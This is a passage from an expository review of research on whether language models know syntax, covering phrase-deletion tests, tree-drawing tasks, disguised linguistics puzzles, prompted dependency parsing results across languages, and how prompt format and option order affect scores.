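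Liberman's argument makes the deletion results less remarkable, but it also reduces the need to explain them as recall of annotated text. If counting pairs of words can find some phrases, a language model that learns from much longer contexts should not need a treebank to learn that "some" and "orders" belong together. Three-word expressions are much easier than whole sentences, however. One commenter doubted that the approach would extend to agreement or pronoun reference, and Liberman replied that there have been many statistical approaches to those as well.

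Word statistics did influence the deletions. Liu and colleagues used a dictionary of common word combinations to look up how strongly each verb in the matched English sentences was associated with its preposition. When the association was strong, as in "look at", people and ChatGPT were more likely to keep the verb and preposition together and remove only the noun phrase. The correlation was 0.44 for people and 0.56 for ChatGPT.

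### The referees' concerns

Two of the journal's three referees suggested that ChatGPT might be recalling annotated text. One said its training data might include phrases already labelled as noun phrases in scientific articles. The other noted that the Penn Treebank is very widely used and that ChatGPT can write trees in its format without being shown an example. Liu and colleagues replied with three further analyses.

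The researchers replaced the content words in the matched sentences with random words of the same part of speech, which gave grammatical nonsense such as "The obvious summer lies on the retrieval". At first, ChatGPT refused to answer in more than a third of the English tests. In a new version, with demonstrations closer in structure to the test sentences, its constituent rate rose above 70%. ChatGPT could not have memorized these sentences in training, and it is unlikely to have relied on their meaning. It could still have memorized labels, because "the retrieval" consists of real words that a treebank might mark as a noun phrase.

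They also argued that ChatGPT could not have learned from treebanks to prefer keeping "look at" together, because treebanks give all the matched sentences of this type the same structure. That is true, but ChatGPT could have learned about phrases from treebanks and about common word combinations from ordinary text.

The remaining analysis is more convincing. Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to parse the same sentences explicitly. Its explicit trees matched the treebank about as well as the trees rebuilt from its deletions, but the two kinds of tree often differed, and their scores across sentences had correlations below 0.42. The rebuilt trees accounted for more of ChatGPT's own deletions, since the algorithm had chosen them to do so. But they also accounted for people's deletions better than the explicit trees did, and the algorithm had not used people's answers to build them. If ChatGPT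 had solved John's game by silently parsing each sentence in the treebank's style, the explicit trees should have accounted for the deletions at least as well. It could still have used treebank knowledge in some less direct way.

One referee still objected in the next round that ChatGPT might have partly memorised the material or used some other strategy. Liu and colleagues answered that they had meant to show that the result also holds for sentences ChatGPT could not have seen, not to prove that no test material had leaked into the training data.

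The same referee asked whether people might be using grammar they had learned at school. Liu and colleagues replied that people's constituent rate might then have risen over the 24 tests, as they gradually realised that the task was about grammar, but it did not. Some people could still have realised this at once. Reliance on grammar lessons is a greater concern for a model, because its training data may include far more of them than a person gets at school.

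### Drawing trees for new sentences

Another approach is to ask explicitly for a linguist's analysis of material that nobody has analysed before. For *Large linguistic models*, Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes (2023) wrote 120 new problems, 30 for each of four tasks. The February 2025 version of the paper tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Three graduate students in linguistics marked each part of each answer right or wrong, and the majority decided.

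Three of the tasks involved drawing trees:

- **Ambiguity.** "Eliza wanted her cast out" can mean that she wanted a medical cast removed or that she wanted a woman expelled. The model had to draw a tree for each reading.
- **Recursion**, in which a phrase contains another of the same type. Given "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented", the model had to identify the type of recursion, draw the tree and add another layer. By inserting "that the philosopher" and "admired", o1 correctly added a third clause inside the other two.
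- **Movement.** In "When do you think she will arrive?", many linguists analyse "when" as having started after "arrive" and moved to the front. The model had to mark its original position in the tree.

The fourth task used invented languages, each consisting of 40 made-up words that followed one sound rule. In one language, "affo", "uvvilis" and "amessi" have double consonants, but "hao" has a single "h". The rule is that fricatives (sounds such as "f", "v" and "s") double between vowels. The model had to state which sounds change, what they become, and in what environment.

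| Part of the task | o1 (%) | Other three models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trees for both readings of an ambiguous sentence | 63 | 33 or less |
| Trees showing recursion | 87 | about 36 |
| Trees showing movement | 93 | 20 to 27 |
| Environment of a sound rule | 63 | below 14 |

The gap was much smaller on easier parts. For example, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and o1 all identified the sounds before and after the change about 68% of the time, although the prompt listed the relevant sounds. All the models were nearly perfect at saying whether a sentence was ambiguous or recursive. These were poor tests, because every sentence in the ambiguity task was ambiguous, so a model could score 100% by always answering "yes".

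The grading was fairly generous, since the students judged only the skill being tested and a tree could pass despite unrelated mistakes. There was also no comparison with people. Even so, a model that had only memorised some trees would be unlikely to mark movement correctly in 28 of 30 new sentences.

o1's success at drawing trees does not show that it discovered phrases in ordinary text. The prompts asked for trees in the style of X-bar theory, a standard framework in syntax textbooks. Beguš and colleagues chose it partly because the models had probably seen it in training, and they accept that a model must have read annotated examples to learn the notation. A model could not pass the test by recalling a particular sentence's tree, but it did have to recall the framework. Reading about the framework was evidently not enough, since the other models had presumably read about it too and mostly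 failed. Beguš and colleagues suggest that o1's written reasoning made the difference, which is plausible, though o1 may differ from the other models in many other ways.

The invented languages are a stricter test because no treebank or textbook contains their words. But many of their rules are familiar, and a model that has read about languages in which certain consonants lose their voicing at the ends of words could guess this rule after a few examples. Beguš and colleagues therefore included some rules that are rare or unnatural in human languages, such as the doubling of fricatives, and o1 solved some of them. This is good evidence that o1 can work out a pattern from data, but weak evidence about how it knows English, because the prompt contained all the data it needed.

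### Puzzles in disguise

Linguistics olympiads set similar problems using real languages. Contestants receive some words or sentences in a language they don't know, usually with translations, and must work out enough of the grammar to translate new ones. These puzzles are an imperfect test of models because the answers are often online and a model may already know something of the language. *UNVEILING* (2025) checked for this by giving GPT-4o the questions without the data needed to solve them. As a result, it discarded 7 of 48 puzzles from one collection and 22 of 45 from another, *LINGOLY* (2024), which included better-documented languages such as Nepali and Romani. *LINGOLY* had itself used a similar comparison to penalise memorisation.

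In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the puzzles instead. For each puzzle, experts wrote rules for swapping letters that changed the spelling of the unfamiliar language but kept every pattern needed for the solution. Suppose an invented language forms plurals by adding "-ta", so that "kemi" becomes "kemita". Swapping k with p, e with o, m with l and t with s gives "poli" and "polisa". A solver can still see that the plural adds an ending, now "-sa", but remembering the original words no longer helps. The benchmark has 1,203 questions, divided into 6,995 parts.

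Scores for the best reasoning models fell from about 0.59 on the original puzzles to 0.48 on the disguised ones. Khouja and colleagues conclude that models use knowledge and memory as shortcuts. The fall is only a rough measure of this, because unfamiliar spellings may also be harder to process. They may break into awkward tokens, for example, which would lower the score even if the model had never seen the puzzle. The more important result may be that models could still solve a large share of the problems when they could hardly have remembered the answers or recognised the words.

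Disguising a language does not remove a model's general knowledge of languages. Training on many grammars will bias a model towards analyses with plurals, cases and verb endings, and may help it recognise a typical olympiad puzzle. Human contestants use this kind of knowledge too, so using it is fair in a test of reasoning. But the results don't show whether the model could have found the structure without training on any linguistics.

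New puzzles avoid both leaked answers and the side effects of altered spelling. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues describe a competition on the unseen individual problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad. Members of the official jury marked models' answers by the same criteria as the contestants'. Models may still know the languages in new puzzles, so the best test would also alter the spelling. Prompting models to parse languages with very little annotated text, as researchers have done with new treebanks for African languages, also limits what they can recall.

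### Training without annotated text

Every model in these studies may have trained on linguistic annotation, so no choice of test sentences can completely rule out its influence. Researchers could rule it out by training two models on the same ordinary text and adding treebanks, grammar books and linguistics papers for only one of them. They would then give both models John's game. If the model without the annotated text removed phrases about as often as the other, it must have learned from ordinary text to treat them as units. If only the model with the annotated text removed phrases, the results for ChatGPT would probably depend on annotation too, even though the prompt never mentions grammar.

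Grammar would be hard to filter out completely, because dictionaries, language courses and online discussions all contain some. Models small enough to train twice might also not understand the game, though researchers could make it easier by giving several demonstrations and comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, such as "We put together" and "We put some", instead of asking the model to write one.

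The experiment should also include demonstrations in which the removed words do not form a phrase, such as removing "had an" from "She had an idea" to leave "She idea". A referee suggested something similar, but Liu and colleagues did not try it because they expected people and models to follow whatever the demonstration showed. The test would still be informative if it measured how easily they did so. If a model learned to remove non-phrases as readily as phrases, phrases would have no special status for it, and its constituent rate would mostly reflect the demonstrations, which always removed a phrase in the original study.

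Finally, the test sentences could use invented words, as in "The florp dacked a zibbet near the mup". Unlike "The obvious summer lies on the retrieval", this sentence has no nouns or verbs that a model could have seen labeled. Only the word order, the grammatical words and the ending "-ed" indicate its structure. If a model trained without annotated text still removed "a zibbet" or "near the mup" rather than "zibbet near", it could not be repeating anyone's analysis.

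## Why prompted models fall short on full parse trees

GPT-NeoX tagged most English words correctly when prompted with a single tagged sentence, but prompting for a complete parse tree has usually worked much less well. The model may fail to identify how the words in a sentence are related. Or it may identify the relations but follow different conventions from the treebank's annotators, for instance by making "are" instead of "table" the root of the "keys" sentence. UAS and LAS do not distinguish between these two causes.

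### A parsing prompt and its output

*Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format* (Matsuda, Ma and Asahara, 2025) gives an example with the sentence "I'm just speculating now." The prompt gives the model the role of a linguist who specialises in Universal Dependencies. It lists the words, with "'m" separate from "I", and specifies a table with each word's number, its tag, the number of its head and its relation to that head. The main predicate should have 0 as its head. The correct output is below, with a last column added to explain the relations.

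| Number | Word | Tag | Head | Relation | Meaning of the relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | PRON | 4 | nsubj | Subject of the verb |
| 2 | 'm | AUX | 4 | aux | Auxiliary of the verb |
| 3 | just | ADV | 4 | advmod | Adverb modifying the verb |
| 4 | speculating | VERB | 0 | root | Main predicate |
| 5 | now | ADV | 4 | advmod | Adverb modifying the verb |
| 6 | . | PUNCT | 4 | punct | Punctuation |

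The other five words all depend on "speculating", the fourth word, so the model has to write 4 in five of the six rows. A model could connect "I" with "speculating" and still give the wrong number, and miscounting is a real risk in a sentence of 30 words. Because the model's output is unconstrained, it can also produce a table that is not a tree. It might name two roots, give a head number higher than the number of words, or make two words depend on each other.

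### Early attempts

Researchers began asking chatbots for parse trees in 2023. *ChatGPT is a Potential Zero-Shot Dependency Parser* (2023) was optimistic but warned that the prompt's format might significantly affect the output and that the model's training data was unknown.

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Constituency Parsing using LLMs*, asked language models for phrase trees, written as text in one of three ways. The first used nested brackets, so that "Singapore is located in Asia" began "(S (NP (NNP Singapore)) (VP (VBZ is)". The second listed the steps a parser takes to build the tree, and the third used short sentences such as "'in Asia' is a prepositional phrase". In a later version of the paper, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters did best with brackets, but its F1 with five demonstrations was only 26.4, compared with about 96 for the best parsers trained for the task.

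Many of the trees the models produced were invalid, and others were unfaithful to the sentence. Punctuation caused so much trouble that Bai and colleagues replaced it with special symbols. They reduced the faults by showing models examples of bad trees and by having two additional model agents check the output. Their best F1 without ordinary demonstrations was 76.9. Since checking the brackets can raise a model's score, some of the lost points must have come from errors other than grammatical ones.

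### Baselines that never see the sentence

A program can reach a UAS of 30% without reading the sentence, so that score doesn't by itself show grammatical knowledge. Ezquerro, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2025), in *Better Benchmarking LLMs for Zero-Shot Dependency Parsing*, therefore compared models with baselines that cannot see the words. Three of these baselines follow simple rules, which the table applies to the nine-word "keys" sentence. Where a rule picks the root at random, the score is an average over all nine choices.

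| Rule | UAS on the "keys" sentence (%) |
|---|---|
| Choose a random root and attach every other word to it | 11 |
| Attach each word to the previous one | 0 |
| Choose a random root, attach the other words to the next one, and attach the last word to the root | 31 |

The last rule, attaching each word to the next one, does well here because English puts "the" before its noun, so "the" often depends on the next word. In a language with a different word order, attaching each word to the previous one might do better.

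The other baselines draw random trees. One rules out crossing links, which are rare in most languages. Another draws a random tree and arranges its words to make the links as short as possible, since real sentences tend to have short links. The last samples a tree from a treebank, using the length of the sentence but none of its words.

Ezquerro and colleagues tested Gemma, Llama and Mistral models on English, French, German and Hindi. Most could not beat the best baseline. Only the newest and largest Llama models did so in most languages, and even their scores were low. The researchers concluded that accurate zero-shot parsing "is not forthcoming with open LLMs".

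In an example on the paper's poster, a model parsing "What if Google Morphed into GoogleOS?" surrounded its table with conversational text, marked both "What" and "Morphed" as roots, and gave "GoogleOS" a head numbered 8, although the sentence has only seven tokens. Ezquerro and colleagues removed the extra text and repaired the tree before scoring it, but the models still failed. The prompt also included a complete parse of another sentence, "The trial begins again Nov. 28.", so it was one-shot by the usual definition, and the models had seen the format.

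A model can lose to these baselines despite having some knowledge of syntax. A baseline that links neighbouring words attaches many articles correctly, and a model that analyses the sentence correctly can still lose those points by misnumbering its rows. Later results also contradict the conclusion about open models. In a 2026 study, Qwen2.5 72B, an open model from 2024, reached a UAS of 75.7 on English without demonstrations. The prompt numbered the words and listed the permitted tags and relations. Ezquerro and colleagues had not tested Qwen, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the prompt rather than the model.

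### Tags first

The high scores that Matsuda and colleagues report with their prompt come from fine-tuned models. After training on the 12,544 sentences of an English treebank, GPT-4o mini reached an LAS of 91.4 when it wrote the whole table at once, about the same as UDPipe 2.0, a conventional parser. It reached 93.1 when it wrote the tags first and then the heads and relations, and 93.5 when it wrote the heads and relations in separate steps too. They also found that tables rarely produced invalid trees. On the English test set, there were only three cases of words depending on each other in a circle, all from one model, and no tree had more than one root.

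During fine-tuning, the models tagged words well almost from the start, while their scores for heads and relations rose gradually. Matsuda and colleagues infer that the models could already tag words but had to learn to parse. But a model that could already interpret the sentences, and was learning the treebank's conventions, would show the same pattern.

They also fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 17 languages together and tested it on languages absent from the fine-tuning data. It reached a UAS of 92.4 on Greek and 89.6 on Swedish. The model must have learned a good deal about Greek before fine-tuning, then learned from the other treebanks how to annotate it. It reached only 67.9 on Turkish and 72.3 on Vietnamese, so shared annotation conventions were not enough for every language.

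For models that are only prompted, the evidence on tagging before parsing is mixed. Adel, Alhafni and Habash (2026), in *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models*, had each model analyse the words of a sentence, then included that analysis in the prompt for the tree. This raised GPT-5.2's LAS from 52.3 to 57.4 without demonstrations and from 78.4 to 80.7 with them. Gemini 3 Flash gained less than a point in both cases. Qwen3 lost 4 points without demonstrations, probably because its word analyses were poor. Tags can even hurt a fine-tuned parser. *Extending omnes flores for the EvaLatin 2026 Dependency Parsing Tasks* (2026) reports that adding tags to a Latin parser's input raised LAS by 0.5 to 1 point on prose but lowered it by 5 points on poetry.

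### Written rules

If models fail mainly because they do not know the annotation rules, giving them the rules should help a lot. Ginn and Palmer (2025), in *LLM Dependency Parsing with Symbolic Rules*, tried this with GPT-4o on eight languages, including Bambara, Cantonese and K'iche'. They compared three kinds of help:

- rules that GPT-4o had written itself after seeing five parsed sentences, such as that a noun can have a determiner depending on it
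- a list of the heads and relations that each word had in the treebank
- the official Universal Dependencies guidelines for the language

All three improved parsing when the prompt had no demonstrations, but none made a real difference when it had five. The guidelines helped least, although they were closest to what human annotators use. Ginn and Palmer suggest that either the model could not apply the guidelines or the guidelines leave out too much that annotators already know.

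This result counts against the simplest version of the convention explanation. But people also learn annotation partly from worked examples, and the guidelines for a language may include pages of exceptions irrelevant to the sentence being parsed. The word lists helped more than the guidelines, though they contain no general rules of grammar, which suggests that models use specific precedents more easily than rules.

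GPT-4o's own rules had a different weakness. They did not mention word order, so in one Bambara sentence they allowed a particle to depend on either a pronoun or a noun. The model chose the noun, which was consistent with the rules but wrong.

### Choosing the demonstrations

Demonstrations help most when they resemble the sentence to be parsed. Adel and colleagues showed this by giving Qwen3 a single parsed Arabic sentence as the demonstration. They measured similarity by how many short strings of characters and words the two sentences shared.

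| Demonstration | UAS | LAS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 28.9 |
| Least similar sentence | 43.2 | 29.7 |
| Random sentence | 55.7 | 46.3 |
| Most similar sentence | 68.8 | 61.5 |

All three demonstrations showed the output format, but the least similar one added less than a point, so learning the format cannot explain the 33-point gain from the most similar one. A similar sentence is more likely to contain the same constructions and show how the annotators treat them. It may also contain some of the same phrases, whose links the model can copy. The treebank includes the Quran and both parts of the Bible, where phrases probably recur often.

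Similar structure matters as well as similar wording. Afridi, Ali and Passarotti (2026), in *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing*, looked for English sentences with a similar pattern of tags. A conventional tagger labels the new sentence, and a program turns the tags into 306 numbers, mostly the frequencies of pairs of neighbouring tags. It then finds the three treebank sentences of similar length whose numbers match best. For the "keys" sentence, it might choose "The windows of the house are behind a fence". A search by meaning might choose a sentence about furniture with a completely different structure.

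With three demonstrations chosen this way, gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, reached an LAS of 72.4 and Qwen2.5 72B reached 73.2. With demonstrations chosen by meaning, both scored 70.5. Using the same three demonstrations for every sentence gave 67.3 and 65.3, about 2.5 points more than using none. Afridi and colleagues restricted sentence length only when matching tags, so part of the advantage over choosing by meaning may come from length.

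Retrieving demonstrations makes prompting less appealing in practice, because it requires a treebank, and someone with that much annotated text could train a parser instead. With ten demonstrations per sentence, Adel and colleagues used about two thirds of the sentences in their training treebank.

### Results in 2026

The table gives the main results of three studies from 2026. Afridi and colleagues used three retrieved demonstrations, and Adel and colleagues used ten. *AfriSUD* (Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues, 2026) used five random demonstrations in each of nine African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Yorùbá and Wolof. The table shows its averages across the nine languages. All three studies gave the models sentences already divided into words. Each cell shows UAS, then LAS.

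| Language | Model | No demonstrations | With demonstrations | Trained parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | gpt-oss-120b | 75.1 / 64.7 | 80.4 / 72.4 | 90.7 / 88.0 |
| English | Qwen2.5 72B | 75.7 / 62.9 | 82.1 / 73.2 | 90.7 / 88.0 |
| Arabic | Llama 4 Scout | 43.0 / 28.3 | 73.7 / 67.4 | 91.7 / 89.3 |
| Arabic | Qwen3 80B | 40.8 / 26.9 | 79.3 / 73.8 | 91.7 / 89.3 |
| Arabic | GPT-5.2 | 84.1 / 72.8 | 88.6 / 85.0 | 91.7 / 89.3 |
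| Arabic | Gemini 3 Flash | 85.1 / 78.3 | 90.7 / 88.2 | 91.7 / 89.3 |
| African | Gemma 3 27B | 38.5 / 6.1 | 51.8 / 35.1 | 84.4 / 77.5 |
| African | GPT-5.2 | 40.4 / 16.5 | 66.5 / 52.5 | 84.4 / 77.5 |
| African | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.8 / 42.4 | 73.0 / 59.2 | 84.4 / 77.5 |

The studies used different annotation schemes and scoring rules, so the table cannot show that models are better at Arabic than at English. The English studies also tested older, weaker models than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest models here. In Arabic, the best prompted models now come close to a trained parser, although the parser still scores higher in every row. Newer models may have narrowed the gap further.

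Invalid trees explain little of the remaining shortfall. In the English study, 96.5% to 99.1% of outputs were valid trees, and gpt-oss produced the fewest valid trees in the condition where its LAS was highest.

Written reasoning had opposite effects on the two English models. It raised gpt-oss's LAS from 64.7 to 70.0 but lowered Qwen's from 62.9 to 61.7. The reasoning prompt also included one worked example, so Afridi and colleagues could not separate the effect of reasoning from that of the example. Having each model review its own parse then raised the scores by 0.4 and 1.9 points. With gpt-oss, the review corrected 703 words and introduced errors in 606 that had been right.

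The Arabic study also tested tagging, but its task was much more demanding than assigning the 17 tags that Blevins and colleagues used. A model had to give 14 features of each word, including gender, case and any attached prepositions or pronouns, and the answer counted only if all 14 were right. Without demonstrations, GPT-5.2 got 39.7% of words right and Gemini 48.8%. Ten retrieved demonstrations raised these to 86.2% and 86.6%. Qwen3 rose from 13.9% to 76.5% and Llama 4 from 7.7% to 57.4%. The conventional tagger scored 96.3%.

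Some of the remaining errors are disagreements about what to record. The Arabic word for "students" is feminine singular in form but refers to several people and behaves as a masculine plural. Gemini often gave the second analysis, whereas the answer key used the first. Gemini was also less accurate than the tagger on grammatical case, but most of that gap came from words that the annotators had marked "undefined". Without those words, Gemini's accuracy was 98.6% and the tagger's was 98.4%.

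### How much is convention

The Arabic study provides a fairly direct test of how much the scheme matters, although that was not its purpose. The researchers had models parse news text from the Penn Arabic Treebank under two schemes, with 1,963 test sentences for each. With ten demonstrations, Gemini 3 Flash reached an LAS of 85.2 under CATiB, a scheme for Arabic with only eight relations, even though it had to divide the text into words itself. Under Universal Dependencies, with the words already divided, it reached 64.2. The two tasks were not equally hard, because Universal Dependencies has more relations and its prompt also asked for tags and other features. Still, the 21-point gap is very unlikely to reflect a difference in how well Gemini understood the Arabic.

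The African results also depend on an unusual annotation scheme. Buzaaba and colleagues used Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), which makes prepositions and auxiliaries the heads of their phrases. The "keys" sentence shows how much this changes the parse.

| Word | Head in Universal Dependencies | Head in SUD |
|---|---|---|
| The | keys | keys |
| keys | table | are |
| to | cabinet | keys |
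| the | cabinet | cabinet |
| cabinet | keys | to |
| are | table | none (root) |
| on | table | are |
| the | table | table |
| table | none (root) | on |

Only the three articles have the same head in both schemes. A model that gave a perfect Universal Dependencies tree would therefore get a UAS of 33% under SUD. Without demonstrations, GPT-5.2 averaged 40.4% in the African languages. If it was partly following Universal Dependencies, the better-known scheme, that score greatly understates its knowledge of those languages.

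Some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors fit this explanation. It often attached a series of auxiliaries separately instead of in a chain, and in Yorùbá it made the main verb the root instead of the focus marker *ni*. Universal Dependencies generally makes the main verb the head of its auxiliaries, so a model trained on that scheme should produce at least some of these "errors", though Buzaaba and colleagues treat them as difficulties with the constructions themselves.

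Even when GPT-5.2 found the right head in an African language without demonstrations, it labeled the relation correctly only 41% of the time (16.5 ÷ 40.4). One random demonstration raised this to 71%, and five raised it to 79%. Its LAS rose by 23.4 points with the first demonstration and by another 12.6 with the next four. As with GPT-NeoX's tagging, most of the early gain must come from learning the conventions for the answer, whether relation names or rules for choosing heads.

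Five demonstrations are not enough for a model to learn every label, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the right head for 65% of the words labelled comp:poss, which marks possessives, but without demonstrations it never used the label correctly. Nearly all of these words are in Kinyarwanda, where the label occurs about 63 times per thousand words. Five Kinyarwanda sentences of average length should contain seven or eight cases, but with five demonstrations Gemini got only 7.5% right. It mostly used broader labels such as "object" instead. Similarly, when Blevins and colleagues shuffled the tags, GPT-NeoX kept using the old ones. A model can therefore keep losing points on an unfamiliar convention after seeing it several times, and an error that remains after demonstrations is not necessarily an error of syntax.

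Similarly, in the English results, gpt-oss correctly analysed only 44% of linking verbs such as "are", and Qwen 53%, even with the best demonstrations. Making "are" the head usually misplaces the subject too. In the test set, gpt-oss got about 325 of the 584 linking verbs wrong and about 420 of the 1,950 ordinary subjects. If every mistake with a linking verb also misplaced a subject, the convention for linking verbs would explain about three quarters of the subject errors. The true share is probably lower, since some of the linking-verb mistakes may involve only the label.

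### What convention does not explain

In Arabic, Qwen3 without demonstrations gave the right label to 60.6% of words but the right head to only 40.8%, the reverse of the pattern in the African languages. Its wrong heads may come from miscounting words or from misanalyzing the sentences. The prompt listed all eight relations and explained how to attach prepositions, possessives and relative clauses. GPT-5.2 found 84.1% of the heads with the same instructions, so they were clear enough for a stronger model to follow.

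Models also do worse on longer sentences, which conventions do not obviously explain, since they are the same at every length. With the best demonstrations, Qwen2.5's LAS in English fell from 78.0 on sentences of up to ten words to 69.4 on those of 31 to 50 words, and gpt-oss's fell from 78.9 to 62.6. Long sentences contain more uncertain attachments, but the models may also lose track of which word is which. Without demonstrations, Qwen2.5 scored almost the same on short sentences (61.7) as on long ones (61.5). The demonstrations helped much more with the short sentences, perhaps because unfamiliar conventions had been the main obstacle there.

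Models also clearly lack knowledge of some languages. GPT-5.2 tagged only 55.9% of Efik words correctly without demonstrations and 66.0% with five. In Naija, an English-based creole, it tagged 85.2% and 86.5% correctly. Both languages use the same part-of-speech tags, so unfamiliar tags cannot explain the difference. A model that often cannot tell nouns from verbs in Efik is unlikely to work out the structure of Efik sentences.

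The gap between a prompted model and a trained parser is an imperfect measure of how well the model handles syntax, because the parser also learns the annotators' habits. Adel and colleagues found that the Arabic treebank often gives a passage several roots, while the older version of their trained parser could produce only one. They allowed it more than one without retraining it, and its LAS rose from 87.5 to 89.3. That change moved the parser from below Gemini's score of 88.2 to above it.

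Human annotators also disagree about parse trees. Two trained native speakers who annotated the same Kinyarwanda sentences agreed on 82.2% of heads and 76.0% of heads with labels. In Runyankore the figures were 95.9% and 94.7%. A shortfall of a few points in Kinyarwanda might reflect such disagreement rather than model error, but Gemini's LAS of 50.3 with five demonstrations is too low for ordinary disagreement to explain.

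The size of the treebank does not fully predict how far a prompted model trails a trained parser. In Ginn and Palmer's tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the best trained parser in Komi Zyrian, which had 438 training sentences. It trailed by 22 points of LAS in Nigerian Pidgin, which had 6,352, and by about 21 points in Yorùbá, which had only 182.

For the strongest models in languages they know well, unfamiliar annotation conventions probably account for more of the zero-shot shortfall than gaps in syntactic knowledge. The best evidence is that scores on Arabic news text differ greatly between two annotation schemes, and that a few relevant examples bring the models close to a trained parser. For smaller models, and for languages such as Efik, missing knowledge is probably a large part of the problem. The English scores are mixed evidence, since some of the errors follow from known conventions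 but the models still trail the parser by 9 or 10 points on heads alone.

### An experiment to separate the two

Researchers could start by giving the same test to educated English speakers who have never seen a dependency tree, with the same instructions and three demonstrations that gpt-oss received. They already understand ordinary English sentences, so apart from slips, their errors would show how many points test-takers lose because of the annotation conventions. If they also scored about 72, there would be little reason to think the model was missing any syntax. If they scored 85, the conventions alone could not explain the model's result.

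For each link that a model got wrong, the researchers could then ask a question in ordinary words. If the model attached "with a trap" to "the rat" in "The guy caught the rat with a trap", they would ask what the guy used to catch the rat. A correct answer would suggest that the model had understood the sentence but made a mistake when writing the tree. Some of the sentences should describe unlikely situations, such as a rat having a trap, so that the model could not simply guess the answer.

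An easier test needs no new participants or prompts. Software can convert SUD trees into Universal Dependencies, so researchers could score the existing outputs for the African languages against both versions of the reference trees. If GPT-5.2's UAS without demonstrations rose from 40 to 60 or 70 under Universal Dependencies, the model had been following that scheme instead of SUD. If the score stayed near 40, the model had probably failed to find the structure under either scheme or had misnumbered the words.

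A probe like the one Müller-Eberstein and colleagues built for labelled trees could help with the remaining cases. Researchers would train it on other sentences annotated in the same scheme, check it on a model with random parameters, and apply it to the sentences that an open model parses badly. If the probe found links that the model left out of its table, the problem would lie in producing the answer. Failing to find them would be less informative, as with any probe.

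## How wording, order and format change the answer

Changing a prompt's demonstrations, labels or layout can shift a model's tagging or parsing score by tens of points, even though what the model learned in training stays the same. Linguists who use prompts to measure grammatical knowledge therefore need to find out how much of each score comes from the prompt.

Psychologists judge a test by its reliability and its validity. A test is reliable if it gives the same result when someone repeats it or changes a detail that should not matter, such as which of two sentences comes first. It is valid if it measures what the researcher wants to measure, and a prompt can be reliable without being valid.

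Most of the early evidence on reliability comes from general benchmarks rather than tests of grammar. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews several studies from 2024. Sclar and colleagues changed only separators, capital letters and spacing, which changed models' scores. Mizrahi and colleagues reworded the instructions for 39 tasks and tested 20 models on more than 6.5 million items. This changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. Cao and colleagues found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which scored 9.4% with the worst. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that Sclar and colleagues concluded that researchers should report the variation across plausible formats instead of a single score.

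### Changing one thing at a time

The order of the options can matter a great deal in a grammar test. The Chinese word *ziji* means "self" but does not show person or gender, so a reader of "She knows that I trust self" has to work out who it refers to. Here it can only mean "myself". *Language Models at the Syntax-Semantics Interface* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on pairs of sentences, one spelling out the right reading and the other a wrong one. The prompt asked which sentence sounded more natural, A or B.

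| Model and sentences | Right sentence always A (%) | Right sentence always B (%) | Random order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, constructed | 98.0 | 31.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-3.5, natural | 96.5 | 45.5 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o, constructed | 55.5 | 84.0 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4o, natural | 98.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 |

Changing only the order of the options moved GPT-3.5's score on the constructed sentences by 67 points. The model can have chosen correctly in both orders for at most 31% of the pairs, so its 65% score in random order is weak evidence of even modest knowledge of *ziji*. Shuffling the options spreads the bias evenly over the test without removing it.

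The bias appeared with all three versions of the question in that study. Other work suggests that synonyms matter less than order in grammar questions. Song and colleagues tried eight wordings, and none brought the answers into close agreement with string probabilities. In Hu and Levy's two sentence-level tasks, the kind of prompt made almost no difference to that agreement. Instructions that restrict the answers can have a larger effect. The "yes" bias mostly disappeared when Hu and colleagues gave models the same instructions that people received.

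In tagging experiments by Blevins and colleagues, a different set of ten demonstrations changed GPT-NeoX's accuracy by up to 4.8 points, and using numbers as labels lowered it by 21.6 points. Leaving the repeated words out of the output hurt GPT-J far more than either change. The sets of demonstrations differed in both their sentences and the order of those sentences, so the experiments don't show how much of the 4.8 points came from each. Shuffling a single set would isolate the effect of order. The errors of GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, depended less on the demonstrations than those of a model with 2.7 billion. For named entities, the average correlation between error patterns from different sets was 0.83 in GPT-NeoX and 0.64 in the smaller model.

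Even a demonstration with no content can bias the answers. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave models opinion questions with a sample layout that contained only placeholders, such as "Option 1", and ended "Answer: C". The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave C the highest probability about 85% of the time with this sample, but 32% of the time when an instruction to start with a letter replaced it. The model's written answers were spread much more evenly, so the result also depended on whether the researchers used the probabilities or the written text.

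### First token or full text

The quickest way to score a multiple-choice answer is to compare the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on as the first token of the reply. This works if the model begins with its answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this can fail. The model may begin with other words, as in "I believe the answer is A", or with a word that looks like a label but is not one, as in "A possible answer could be C".

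On MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions, Wang, Ma and colleagues found that the first token and the written answer disagreed on 51.4% of questions for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Its accuracy was 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by written answer. In *Look at the Text* (2024), a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters scored 30.2% by first token, barely above guessing, and 50.8% by written answer. A Mistral model of the same size scored almost the same either way, at 53.2% and 53.6%. When Wang, Ma and colleagues shuffled the options of their opinion questions, written answers changed less than first-token answers for five of the six models.

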